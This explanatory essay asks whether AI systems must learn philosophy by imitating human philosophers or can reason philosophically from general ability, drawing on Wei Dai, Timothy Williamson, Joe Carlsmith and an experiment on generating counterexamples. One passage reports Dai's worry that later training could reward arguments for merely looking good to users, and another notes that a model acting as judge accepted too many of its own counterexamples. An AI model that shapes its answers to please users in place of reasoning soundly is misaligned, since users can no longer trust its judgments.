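# Whether AI must learn philosophy from human philosophers or can reason philosophically from general ability

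## What philosophical reasoning is, and how AI systems learn to reason

AI systems already answer philosophical questions, and people disagree about how they could come to answer them well. One view is that an AI must learn philosophy from human philosophers, by training on their arguments and judgments until it can produce similar ones. The opposing view is that philosophy draws on the same general abilities as other hard thinking. On this view, an AI with those abilities can do philosophy itself, and copying philosophers does little to help an AI that lacks them.

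### Conceptual questions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question "conceptual" if there is no realistic way to find out the true answer and no widely accepted method for settling it. People can still make progress on such questions by considering and debating arguments.

"Is utilitarianism true?" is a conceptual question. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being in total, and moral philosophers do not agree even on what would show it to be true or false. "Is this number prime?" is not a conceptual question, because anyone can answer it by checking whether any smaller whole number from 2 upwards divides the number evenly. The distinction does not depend on difficulty. Cooper and colleagues classify as non-conceptual the very hard question of whether a fast method exists for splitting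 numbers into their prime factors, as well as the question of whether a given chemical causes cancer. Many practical problems involve both kinds of question. For example, what properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, but whether a particular list of those properties contradicts itself is a matter for proof.

An argument is often easier to judge than the conclusion it supports. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob considers two replies. He might bring up trolley cases, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Most people accept diverting the tram onto a track where it kills one person but object to pushing a bystander into its path, although the death toll is the same. Or Bob might say that utilitarianism fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite. A reader with no idea whether utilitarianism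 is true can still assess these replies. The trolley objection is more central to the theory, but it always rests on intuition, meaning a judgment that a person finds compelling before giving an argument for it. The objection from infinity is less central but easier to make rigorous, and it hardly matters if Alice has restricted the theory to finite cases. In support, Cooper and colleagues point out that few of the great debates have ended, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important. This is good evidence that philosophers can agree on what is relevant, but weaker evidence that they can agree on which arguments succeed.

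The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that a proof ends a mathematical debate, perhaps after another round or two of checking, but a philosophical debate may never reach a point where it has to stop. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good. Dai compares philosophy to a hypothetical computer that can change its earlier answers and counts as having solved a problem if it eventually settles on the right one. Someone watching the computer never knows whether its current answer is final. The comparison assumes that there is a right answer, which some philosophers would deny, at least in ethics.

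### The tasks that make up philosophical work

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, describes a common way of doing philosophy. A philosopher proposes an analysis of a concept, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and tests it on unusual cases. Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. Their belief is true and they had a good reason for it, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. The philosopher then has to revise the analysis or give up the intuition, and keeps adjusting both until general principles and judgments about cases fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium.

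Several tasks go into this work, and a person or a machine may be good at one and poor at another.

| Task | In the debate about knowledge |
|---|---|
| Posing a question | Asking whether a true belief with good reasons behind it always amounts to knowledge |
| Proposing an argument | Thinking up the stopped clock |
| Judging an argument | Deciding whether the clock really refutes the analysis |
| Revising one's method | Coming to trust verdicts about odd cases less, or general principles more |
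| Settling on a view | Accepting some account of knowledge, with a suitable degree of confidence |

Dai's model of philosophical reasoning covers proposing, judging and revising. In this model, revision takes place in a hidden state. Past arguments change how a philosopher proposes and judges new ones, but little of that change shows in print, which is one reason Dai doubts that a machine could learn philosophy by imitation. A commenter on Dai's essay would put posing questions first, saying that philosophers are good at cutting a manageable piece out of a big question for some science to work on, but bad at supplying answers. Settling on a view is separate from judging arguments. Two philosophers can agree about the merits of every argument and still reach different views because, as Carlsmith notes, they may endorse different ways of reconciling principles with cases.

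*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) reports that language models did some of these tasks better than others. The researchers began with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "game". One copy of a model produced a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the cycle began again. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, also served as a judge. On a sample of 60 of its own counterexamples, Opus accepted 60% as valid, while five human raters (the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy) accepted 32% on average. In longer runs with three other models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The percentages are dated because stronger models have appeared since, but they show that a system can produce objections fluently and still accept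 too many of them.

### Pretraining and what models have already read

A language model is a very large network of simple computing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly written by humans. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and text from across the internet.

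Every leading language model has therefore been trained on a great deal of human philosophy. The amount is uncertain because developers rarely disclose what is in their training text. In 2025, the company Essential AI released *Essential-Web v1.0*, a collection of web pages containing 24 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If philosophy made up only one part in a thousand of that collection, it would still be 24 billion tokens, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some developers also add philosophy on purpose. The small model in the *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) was trained partly on PhilArchive, the largest open-access archive of philosophy papers, because the model's developers thought that philosophy goes out of date slowly and contains high-quality reasoning.

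Cooper and colleagues presume that pretraining text contains both strong and weak conceptual reasoning, so a model may be able to reason well about a question but not do so until later training or a well-chosen prompt brings out that ability.

General capabilities are abilities useful in many fields, such as inference, abstraction, finding counterexamples and checking one's own reasoning. A careful version of the claim that an AI could do philosophy from these alone is that, after ordinary pretraining, a model needs no further training aimed at reproducing what philosophers say. The claim cannot be that today's models would reason well about free will without having read Hume or Kant, because the leading models have all read them. A bolder claim is that an AI would reinvent philosophy from nothing, but testing it would take a model whose pretraining text contained no philosophy. Essential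 AI labels each document by subject, so a researcher could try to remove the documents labelled as philosophy, though arguments about fairness, blame and broken promises would remain in novels, court judgments and internet forums.

### Reinforcement learning and checkable reward

In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, the model produces attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The scores can come from human preferences or from checkable rewards. In the first method, as *RubricHub* (2026) describes it, people compare the quality of different answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores the attempts. A checkable reward comes from a test that a computer can run without human help, such as whether a program passes its tests, an answer matches the known solution, or proof-checking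 software accepts a proof. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the resulting advances have been greatest on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify.

A conceptual question, by definition, has no such test. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), neither do the vast majority of real-world tasks. A common workaround is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A language model marks an answer on each criterion, and the marks are combined into one score. For a philosophical objection, the criteria might include how clear it is, whether its statements are true, and whether it attacks something central. Cooper and colleagues used these dimensions, among others, in their dataset of rated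 arguments.

The drawback is that training then depends heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. The paper also argues that training can withstand some error in the rewards, though errors that all go in the same direction may be harder to withstand. If developers had used Opus's verdicts to reward counterexamples in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, they would have rewarded many that the human raters rejected.

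### Examples, graders and facts about people

"Learning from philosophers" can mean several things. One is imitation in the strict sense, where developers train the model to reproduce philosophers' arguments and judgments. Philosophers can also grade what the AI comes up with by itself. Finally, an AI may need to know about people in general, not just philosophers, because some questions depend on what people judge or value.

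An AI that learned to reason without examples from human philosophers could still need philosophers to grade its work. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on how skilfully they reason, regardless of whether the philosophers agree with their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to build better systems, which would then grade the next generation. The plan does not require the AI to argue as its graders do, but it relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write.

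An AI that needs neither examples nor graders might still lack facts about people. For example, an AI that reasons better than any living philosopher might have to advise on whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to such a case, and thinks people may care that the AI extends it in their way. The AI would then have to know how people reflect and change their minds, somewhat as a foreign judge who applies French law has to know French law. Carlsmith might find this analogy too detached, because he has compared teaching such philosophy to bringing someone up in a culture.

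Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if the truth in some field depended on human attitudes, an AI would find it more easily, because one can verify what people would care about in given circumstances. That is plausible for what people say after an afternoon's discussion, but optimistic for what they would value after ideal reflection, which nobody has observed. Facts about attitudes also do not settle whether God exists or what time is.

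A page of moral philosophy is both an example of argument and a record of what its author cared about. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to absorb many human intuitions from such text, and notes that current models already describe pointless, intense pain as bad.

### Black-box and white-box approaches

Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) considered how much philosophy the builders of an AI with enormous power over the future would have to understand. Such an AI would run into unsolved problems in ethics, decision theory and most other parts of philosophy. Its builders could try to solve all of these problems beforehand and program in the answers, but they would have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet. Dai described two alternatives. A black-box AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to work on the problems, though its builders cannot explain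 what those philosophers are doing. A white-box AI runs on an explicit understanding of philosophy that its builders have worked out well enough to write as an algorithm.

Dai worried that people cannot easily test or repair a black box because they do not understand it. Dai also thought that the designs then under discussion would need superhuman power before they could produce any philosophy, so they could not be tested safely. The first worry still applies to language models, but the second applies much less because they write philosophy at ordinary levels of ability, and philosophers can read and assess it.

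Dai thought the white box was perhaps the most promising approach, though there was little sign of progress. Science and mathematics show what progress might look like. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction using every computer program that could have generated the data, with more weight given to shorter programs. Mathematics has formal logic and set theory. Both are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing close to them, as a commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) remarks. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* proposes candidate definitions and a tentative formalisation to begin filling this gap and help automate philosophical work.

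Present-day language models do not fit either description well. Their developers have no algorithm for philosophy to give them. The models learn from philosophers' writing, without access to the philosophers' minds, and they also learn from much else. In 2013 Dai also mentioned, in a parenthesis, the possibility that any superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might become philosophical without special effort by its builders, but Dai saw no way to be confident of that in advance.

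## The argument that an AI can do philosophy itself or can hardly do it at all

Ten years after comparing black-box and white-box AI, Dai asked in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) why so few people were trying to make sure that AI systems would be good at philosophy. One commenter replied that AI systems could manage without human teachers. On this view, an AI general enough to have the basic abilities could do philosophy by itself, perhaps better than any human, and an AI without them "can't do it much at all". Spelled out in steps, the argument is:

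1. Philosophy rests on general capabilities, such as inference, abstraction and the ability to reason about imagined cases.
2. An AI that has these capabilities can do philosophy without training on philosophers' arguments and judgments. It may do it better than any human, because it is faster, remembers more and can run as many copies.
3. An AI that lacks these capabilities can copy what philosophers write, but it gains only the surface of philosophy.

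Training an AI to imitate philosophers is therefore either needless or futile.

The commenter stated the conclusion and appealed to basic abilities, but did not explain why an AI might surpass humans or why human examples would not help a less able system. The rest of the argument is therefore a reconstruction.

### Philosophy as a use of general abilities

The commenter took philosophy to be conceptual analysis, the search for definitions that fit how people already use a term. Most people who imagine a raven with dark grey feathers would still call it a raven, so being black is not part of the definition. The commenter compared such intuitions to the output of a neural network that picks out chairs in pictures, although nobody can read a definition of "chair" off the network. To do philosophy, an AI would have to imagine situations, apply its ordinary concepts to them and reason from suppositions.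 It would also need a little creativity to come up with definitions and test cases. These abilities are not peculiar to philosophers, since a lawyer does much the same when asking whether an electric scooter counts as a vehicle under an old by-law.

The commenter thought that general skill could even help with famous disagreements, such as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor has put a thousand dollars in an open box, and a million in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take just the closed one. Dai noted that philosophers split roughly evenly over whether to take both boxes or only the closed one. As an illustration, the commenter suggested that the two camps might be answering different questions. Taking both boxes may be the most useful decision in that situation, while the most useful general method of making decisions may recommend taking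 one. Spotting an ambiguity like this takes no special training in philosophy. Dai's harsher explanation is that many professional philosophers get the problem wrong, which would be another reason not to copy them.

The commenter admitted that conceptual analysis does not obviously cover all of philosophy. It suits questions like "What is knowledge?" better than "Why does anything exist?" But other views of philosophy lead to the same premise. The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science much like the others, according to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*. Dai, who doubts that AI will pick up philosophy easily, still suggested in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that philosophy may be a fully general but painfully slow way of solving problems.

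A general AI may also have a practical reason to get better at philosophy, because confused concepts make other work harder. Another commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called some concepts "spotlighted", meaning that they are simple and useful in so many environments that most minds above a certain level of ability will arrive at them. Recognising such concepts and reasoning well about them is useful too, so the commenter thought that practical AIs with general intelligence were unlikely to struggle with philosophy. This argument is more convincing for topics like probability and causation, where muddled ideas lead to bad predictions, than for whether insect suffering matters, where an AI's mistake may never affect its other work. The commenter also acknowledged that a concept could recur in many minds without being true.

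### Evolution and competence "by default"

General abilities seem to have led humans to philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, solving Newcomb's problem did not help anyone's ancestors have more children. Evolution selected for reproduction, which favoured a broad ability to reason and useful intuitions. People then used these to learn things that evolution had never selected for, including some that nobody can check by observation. They know, for example, that stars still exist after they leave the visible universe, and that the world did not begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age. If general reasoning led humans to such knowledge, building a superintelligence might produce a good philosopher "by default".

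The earliest philosophers also had no philosophers to copy, which supports the either-or argument. But later philosophers had teachers and books, and it is hard to believe they would have got as far without them. This history is stronger evidence for the claim that general abilities are enough to begin philosophy than for the claim that examples add little.

The analogy assumes that people have philosophical knowledge, so it will not persuade someone who thinks philosophers have only made their prejudices consistent. It is also unclear how much of any such knowledge came from reason and how much from inherited intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that a being unable to feel pleasure or pain could not see why one is good and the other bad. An AI might make up for this with intuitions absorbed from human text, but its competence would then depend on what it got from people.

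Bentham's Bulldog also expects AI systems to become better philosophers than humans because developers will aim at something close to philosophical competence, while evolution did not select for it. This argument differs from the one about competence by default. Developers who aim at good philosophy have to decide what counts as good, and they may well turn to philosophers for examples or verdicts.

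Bentham's Bulldog is also not certain that AIs will be competent by default. Careful reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more coherent, in which case a thinker with the wrong starting points will stay wrong. For example, an AI that assumes only human suffering matters could make all its judgments about farming, hunting and medical experiments fit that assumption and never find a contradiction. On the other hand, the intuitions that make a system accurate on questions it can check may also help it with questions it can't. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could, in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

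In a reply to Dai in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a commenter describes how an AI that is much better at science than at philosophy might make itself a good philosopher. Suppose people tell the AI to maximise ethical goodness. If it is trying to do what they meant, it will work hard at philosophy to understand the instruction, and until it understands, it will keep its options open so that a wrong first guess does little damage. The commenter argues that an AI capable of groundbreaking research could surely think of this, and that if it didn't, someone could tell it.

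The reply gives a good reason to expect the AI to try, but a weaker one to expect it to succeed. A scientist can learn from a failed experiment that a theory is wrong, but an AI working on ethics might get no such signal. The reply also depends on the AI trying to do what people meant. Carlsmith expects AIs to become capable of good philosophy by default eventually, and is more worried about whether they will be disposed to use that capability.

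If an AI can do philosophy at all, speed and memory should help it a great deal. Bentham's Bulldog expects faster progress in philosophy than in fields that depend on experiments, because philosophy needs few of them. Dai thinks that a single person has little chance of reaching well-founded confidence on many philosophical problems even in a lifetime of work, and an AI would not face that limit. Leventov (2022), in *Are language models close to the superhuman level in philosophy?*, adds that language models can read all the philosophy ever written. Running many copies of one model helps less than it seems to, because the copies share the same blind spots. If a thousand of them agree about free will, that is closer to one opinion than to a thousand. Speed also has limited value if reasoning yields only coherence, since a faster reasoner with bad starting points would then reach the wrong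 view sooner.

### Copying without the underlying ability

A system can learn what philosophers say about a case without learning why they say it. For example, a system that has read hundreds of discussions of the stopped clock might learn to answer that the person does not know the time. If the person also hears a church bell strike the hour correctly, they have a second, sound reason for their belief, and most people would say that they do know the time. A system that had learned only the usual verdict would probably still say that they do not.

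Dave Orr, who worked on language models at Google, gave a similar warning in answer to Leventov. Orr saw some evidence of reasoning in the models of 2022, but thought their fluent writing mostly created an illusion of it. Although he had studied philosophy only as an undergraduate, he was confident he could write a much better philosophy paper than any model of the time. Today's models are far stronger, so that comparison is out of date, but it is still easy to mistake fluency for reasoning, especially in philosophy, where nobody can look up the answer.

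Leventov had proposed using imitation as one ingredient among several. Developers would train language models on the philosophical literature, link them so that they could criticise and refine arguments, and add reinforcement learning. Leventov wondered whether even the models of 2022, used this way, could produce philosophy that human philosophers would find harder to criticise than anything humans had written. That standard is open to doubt, because an argument can be hard to criticise just because it is vague. But the proposal shows a gap in the either-or argument, which leaves out the possibility that developers could both imitate human philosophy and build general ability.

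The claim that copying gives only the surface also has a problem. Language models got much of their ability to infer and abstract from predicting human text, which is a kind of copying. The third step therefore has to be the narrower claim that more training on philosophers' work adds little once a model has learned what it can from text in general.

### Three systems between the two options

The commenter who proposed this argument listed several abilities that philosophy requires, and an AI could have only some of them, or have all of them in a weak form. The argument would be very hard to reject if philosophy required a single ability that an AI either had completely or lacked. The same commenter worried about superintelligences with "dangerous philosophical blind spots", such as AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent that always updates its beliefs by one fixed rule and so could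 never question that rule.

Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI's difficulty with philosophy to the trouble image generators had with hands when it was written, even in otherwise impressive pictures. Dai collected several explanations for that trouble: hands take many poses, a picture usually shows only part of a hand, and hands make up so little of the training images that a model devotes little of its capacity to them. AI could struggle with philosophy for similar reasons, since philosophy is a small part of the training text and a published paper shows only part of its author's thinking. Image generators have since become much better at hands, so this kind of weakness can be overcome. But a bad step in an argument about personal identity is much harder to spot than a sixth finger.

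An AI might judge arguments well but propose none. If someone described the stopped-clock example to it, it would see that the example refutes the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but it would never have thought of the example on its own. It could still do a good deal of philosophy by refereeing papers and finding the weak premise in an argument for the existence of God.

The AI's developers might try to make up for the missing ability by search. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai considered training a model to evaluate arguments and then using a standard search method to find the ones it rates highest. But even a good model will misjudge some arguments. Suppose one in 10,000 randomly generated objections is good, and the model accepts every good objection and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it will accept the one good objection and about 100 bad ones.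 Dai also mentioned the danger of adversarial examples, which here are bad arguments that exploit the model's errors.

Training on philosophers' objections could help the AI produce better candidates. If it raised the share of good ones to one in ten, the same judge would accept 1,000 good objections and only 90 bad ones. Imitation would then be neither needless nor futile. A defender of the either-or argument could reply that this AI lacks creativity, one of the basic abilities, and so "can't do it much at all." That seems the wrong description of an AI that judges objections so well. Real systems may instead be better at producing objections than at judging them, like the models in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, which produced counterexamples easily but accepted too many of them.

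An AI that is strong in logic and weak in ethics could prove that three moral principles contradict each other but would have no good sense of which one to reject. More skill in logic would not help, because logic shows only that at least one of them must be given up. The AI lacks good starting points, which Bentham's Bulldog feared that reasoning might not supply.

Human judgments might supply them, and then copying would fix a weakness that general ability could not. Leventov doubted that text would be enough, since moral intuitions are partly non-linguistic. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that other parts of philosophy might have the same problem as ethics. A powerful mind could have almost any final goals, and perhaps also almost any prior beliefs or theory of rational decision. If so, developers would have to take steps to make an AI do philosophy the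 way people want. Another commenter thought that the AI might have to start out messy and inconsistent in the ways humans are, and then resolve the inconsistencies as they would.

There is a fairly good reply to the either-or argument. Ordinary pretraining already exposes an AI to a vast number of moral judgments, and the judgments it needs may be those of people in general. Even if it needs more human data, philosophers' arguments may not be the best source.

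An AI might write only a bland survey of positions when asked about free will, but find a new and serious objection when it is first shown three excellent philosophy papers. Three papers are too few to teach it how to reason, so it probably had the ability already. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this may be true of pretrained models.

Whether this AI is a counterexample to the either-or argument depends on what "learning from philosophers" means. The argument holds if it means acquiring an ability from them, since the ability came from elsewhere, but fails if it means benefiting from their work, because without the papers the AI would have gone on writing bland surveys. One way to test what the papers contribute is to replace them with three careful legal judgments. If those worked just as well, the AI would have needed only a signal that someone wanted rigorous work.

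Dai asked how users or developers would know which philosophers a model should emulate, given that people often fail to recognise good philosophy. Dai also worried that a model might learn to do good philosophy in pretraining and then lose that ability when later training rewarded arguments for looking good to users. Such an AI would seem hardly able to do philosophy, and people might draw the wrong conclusion about what it lacked.

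### A sharp threshold or a gradual scale

The phrase "can't do it much at all" suggests a threshold of general ability, below which an AI does almost no philosophy and above which it does philosophy well. If philosophical ability instead rose gradually with general ability, that would not by itself prove that copying human philosophers helps, since training on their work could still add nothing at any level.

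The two pictures are also closer than they seem, because steady improvement at each step of an argument can look like sudden improvement in the whole. Suppose an argument has ten steps, one wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent. An AI that gets each step right with probability *p* then gets the whole argument right with probability *p*¹⁰. Suppose also that training on philosophers' work removes a third of the AI's errors at each step. These figures are invented, but they show how the value of such training could depend on how able the AI already is.

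| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | The same after removing a third of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 35% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 94% |

The either-or argument is roughly right about the weakest and strongest AIs. Copying is of little use to the weakest, which still fails more than 95% of the time, and the strongest hardly needs it. But the argument is wrong about the AI in the middle, because copying raises its success rate from one in three to one in two.

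So far, AI's philosophical ability looks more like a matter of degree. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers somewhat below those of philosophy PhD students and above those of most undergraduates. This is one reader's impression, but a system at that level can clearly do some philosophy and still has a lot to learn. Bentham's Bulldog expects later models to resemble extremely sharp philosophers, better than the best humans at stating claims and raising objections, perhaps without any new kind of ability. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* also predicts that AI will first change philosophy by automating particular tasks, before any machine reasons independently at the level of human philosophers.

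An AI's philosophical ability may also decline gradually from one question to another. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that people do philosophy with rules of thumb learned in areas where experience corrects their mistakes, and that they make more errors as questions get further from those areas. One example was the Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers borrowed from gambling to argue about rational belief. Dai replied that this did not match how Dai came to work on probability and decision theory, and that borrowed rules seemed too coarse to explain detailed philosophical reasoning. If the commenter is right, an AI could be reliable about rational betting and unreliable about the moral status of digital minds, with no clear boundary between the two.

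Much of the either-or argument still holds if philosophical ability is gradual. Making an AI more capable in general would still be a way to make it a better philosopher, a sufficiently capable AI might need no examples, and imitation would do little for a very weak one. But the claim that imitation is pointless for every AI does not hold, which matters because people may rely on systems of middling ability long before better ones exist. If ability is gradual, researchers could also find and correct weaknesses in early systems, whereas tests on systems below a sharp threshold would reveal little about those above it.

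### What each step needs in order to be true

**Philosophy rests on general capabilities.** This step is true only if other fields also use the abilities that philosophers use, and improving those abilities there also improves philosophy. If AI systems kept getting better at mathematics, law and science but not at philosophy, that would be strong evidence against this step.

**An AI with these capabilities can do philosophy unaided.** This claim requires the capabilities to be sufficient for philosophy, not just necessary. Together with ordinary pretraining, they must supply good starting points. The AI must also be able to notice its own mistakes when no experiment or proof exposes them, and to use its ability without first seeing examples of good philosophy. To surpass humans, it must use its extra speed and copies to correct errors rather than repeat them.

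**An AI that lacks the capabilities philosophy requires can learn only to imitate philosophers superficially.** This is true only if training on philosophers' work neither builds the missing capabilities nor makes up for their absence, for example by suggesting better objections to consider. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a moderately able model on philosophers' arguments and another on the same amount of careful argument from other fields. If the claim is true, the two copies should do about equally well on unfamiliar philosophical questions.

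**Imitation is therefore needless or futile.** Even if all three steps are true, this conclusion follows only if few AI systems have just some of the capabilities or weak versions of all of them. If many do, the argument's defenders would have to show that imitation does not help those systems either.

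## Whether philosophy uses the same methods as science and mathematics

The first step of the either-or argument is that philosophy rests on general capabilities. This is easier to believe if philosophers work in much the same way as scientists and mathematicians. Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks they do. Dai suspects philosophy is different enough that an AI could excel at science and still do philosophy badly.

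### Williamson's view of philosophy as a science

Williamson uses "science" for any systematic inquiry. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, he argues that something is wrong with any idea of science that leaves out mathematics, and he counts scholarly history as a science too. These subjects share a serious effort to control for accuracy, follow long-term strategies and correct errors. Williamson admits that in this sense the claim that philosophy is a science is "not very demanding".

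Writing in The Philosopher about his book *Doing Philosophy*, Williamson uses mathematics to show that people can discover truths without experiments. Mathematicians mostly work by deduction, but their proofs start from unproved first principles. Williamson thinks these principles are justified because they unify earlier mathematics, which makes them more like the laws of physics than they seem. He believes that philosophers compare theories in a similar way, although they disagree far more than mathematicians do. For example, a theory of justice gains support if a single principle explains what is wrong with slavery, rigged trials and unequal pay.

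Williamson also denies that philosophers mainly study words or concepts. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he thinks a philosopher of knowledge studies knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist studies birds and not the concept of a bird. So his reason for supporting the first step differs from that of the commenter who took philosophy to be conceptual analysis.

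One reader of the post objected that philosophers cannot leave concepts behind as easily as geometers, who agree on what "point" and "line" mean and then write their proofs. Philosophers also have to ask how people sort the world into categories, and they have to use categories to do it. Another reader replied that scientists depend on concepts too, so the difference is at most one of degree. The history of physics supports this reply, since Einstein had to ask what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time before he could build his theory of relativity. But philosophers have to ask such questions far more often than physicists do.

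Williamson thinks that philosophy starts from common sense. Nigel Collins, a member of the Newcastle Philosophy Society who responded to Williamson's book in The Philosopher, thought that a philosopher's first job was to question common sense. Williamson answered that questioning all of it would leave nothing to reason with, and that anyone who questions only part of it is relying on the rest. He prefers what he takes to be the strategy of scientists, who accept that they will make mistakes and try to find and remove them afterwards. This is a good answer to the demand for certainty, but it is less reassuring about philosophy's prospects, because the strategy works only where mistakes eventually come to light.

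### A Gettier case, step by step

Physicists also use thought experiments, even though these seem like the part of philosophy that is least like science. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of Galileo's argument against the theory that heavy things fall faster than light ones. Suppose someone ties a light object to a heavy one with string and drops both from a tower. When the string pulls tight, the light object should slow the heavy one down. But together they make a still heavier object, which should fall faster than either. The theory therefore gives two incompatible predictions, and Galileo could show this without doing the experiment.

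Imagined cases also test more than real ones can. The same article points out that a fair coin might happen to land heads every time anyone ever tosses it, which would make "This coin always lands heads" true of every actual toss, but only by luck. Similarly, a definition of knowledge could fit everyone who has ever lived and still be wrong about what knowledge is.

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson argues that people judge imagined cases with the everyday ability to work out what would be true if something else were true. A hiker who sees a rock roll down a slope into a bush can picture it rolling on and conclude that, without the bush, it would have ended up in the lake. A programmer does something similar when working out that a program would crash if a user left a box empty.

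The philosopher Edmund Gettier used this ability in 1963 to challenge the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but most philosophers judge that he does not know it.

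Williamson's way of setting out the reasoning can be simplified to three lines:

1. Smith's situation could happen.
2. If it happened, Smith would have a justified true belief that was not knowledge.
3. So a justified true belief that is not knowledge is possible.

The definition says that knowledge and justified true belief go together in every possible case, so one possible exception refutes it.

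To accept the first line, a thinker has to understand the story and check that it is coherent. They must also keep the supposition separate from their beliefs, as people do when they plan for a flood they do not expect.

The second line is harder to establish. Gettier's story leaves open, for example, whether the company slips ten coins into the pocket of everyone it hires and Smith knows about this custom. If so, Smith would have a second, sound reason for his belief, and he would know after all. Readers ignore this possibility because they fill in the story with what is normal, just as the hiker assumes that nobody will catch the rock. Williamson therefore makes the second line a claim about what *would* be true if the story happened, not about every case that fits the description. Readers then have to apply the concepts of truth, justification and knowledge to Smith, as people do in real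 cases, for instance when a court decides whether a landlord knew that a boiler was dangerous.

The third line requires only logic. Mathematicians also routinely use a single exception to refute a definition.

None of these abilities is unique to philosophers, so the example supports the first step of the either-or argument, but it does not show that the abilities are reliable enough. Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, warns that there are fool's counterexamples just as there is fool's gold, and that first impressions can mislead people about both. The models in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment seem to have had this problem, since they accepted many counterexamples that human raters rejected. They could carry out every step but often got the second one wrong.

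How Gettier came up with his cases is also harder to explain than why his readers agreed with him. Almost anyone can follow the story once someone has told it. But philosophers had all the abilities listed above, and they still discussed knowledge for more than two thousand years before his paper made such cases famous.

### From automated science to automated philosophy

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, posted in April 2026, argues that on Williamson's view, if people can build AIs that automate the natural and formal sciences, they can also build AIs that automate philosophy, because otherwise philosophy would be an exception among the sciences.

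The post gives two more specific reasons. One is that the methods of science and philosophy overlap, so an AI that can use scientific methods should also be able to use philosophical ones. The other is that, in Williamson's view, philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than through visionary leaps. If so, developers could run many copies of an AI on different parts of a problem at once, as they might in chemistry.

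The post does not present this argument as convincing overall. It tentatively concludes that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, and was published mainly so that more people would consider the argument.

The argument from small contributions assumes that later researchers can tell which contributions are sound. If an AI chemist reports the wrong melting point, another will probably discover the error when it tries to use the result. But a thousand AI philosophers may build on a subtle mistake about personal identity without anything revealing it. Dividing up the work would then produce a large literature quickly without necessarily making progress.

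The overlap in methods suggests that an AI able to automate science could also do philosophy, but the strength of this inference depends on what automating science includes. An AI that tested millions of molecules against a known disease target would automate a great deal of scientific work without ever having to ask whether the field was using the right concepts. Einstein's work on time did require asking that. AI Impacts argues that research outside an established framework relies on the same core thinking as philosophy, which differs in trying to divide up reality as a whole and not just one field's part of it. If that is right, an AI able to automate *all* of science would already have to reason philosophically, but automating only the routine parts would be much weaker evidence of that ability.

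The important question is whether philosophy offers whatever makes AI good at science. Whether philosophy is called a "science" matters little, because someone could define the word broadly enough to include philosophy and still find that AI learns chemistry much faster.

### Dai's case that philosophy is an exception

In a 2023 comment that the April 2026 post quotes, Dai wrote that people seem to understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that their methods do not look very similar, at least on the surface. Dai was therefore suspicious of the idea that the same AI techniques would work equally well for both.

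The main evidence that philosophy uses different methods is that it has no counterpart to formal logic in mathematics or Solomonoff induction in science. A commenter on the post argued that a good understanding of mathematics and science lets people formalise these fields, make faster progress in them, and build AIs that are better at them. The commenter asked why all of this is going so much worse in philosophy if it is just another science.

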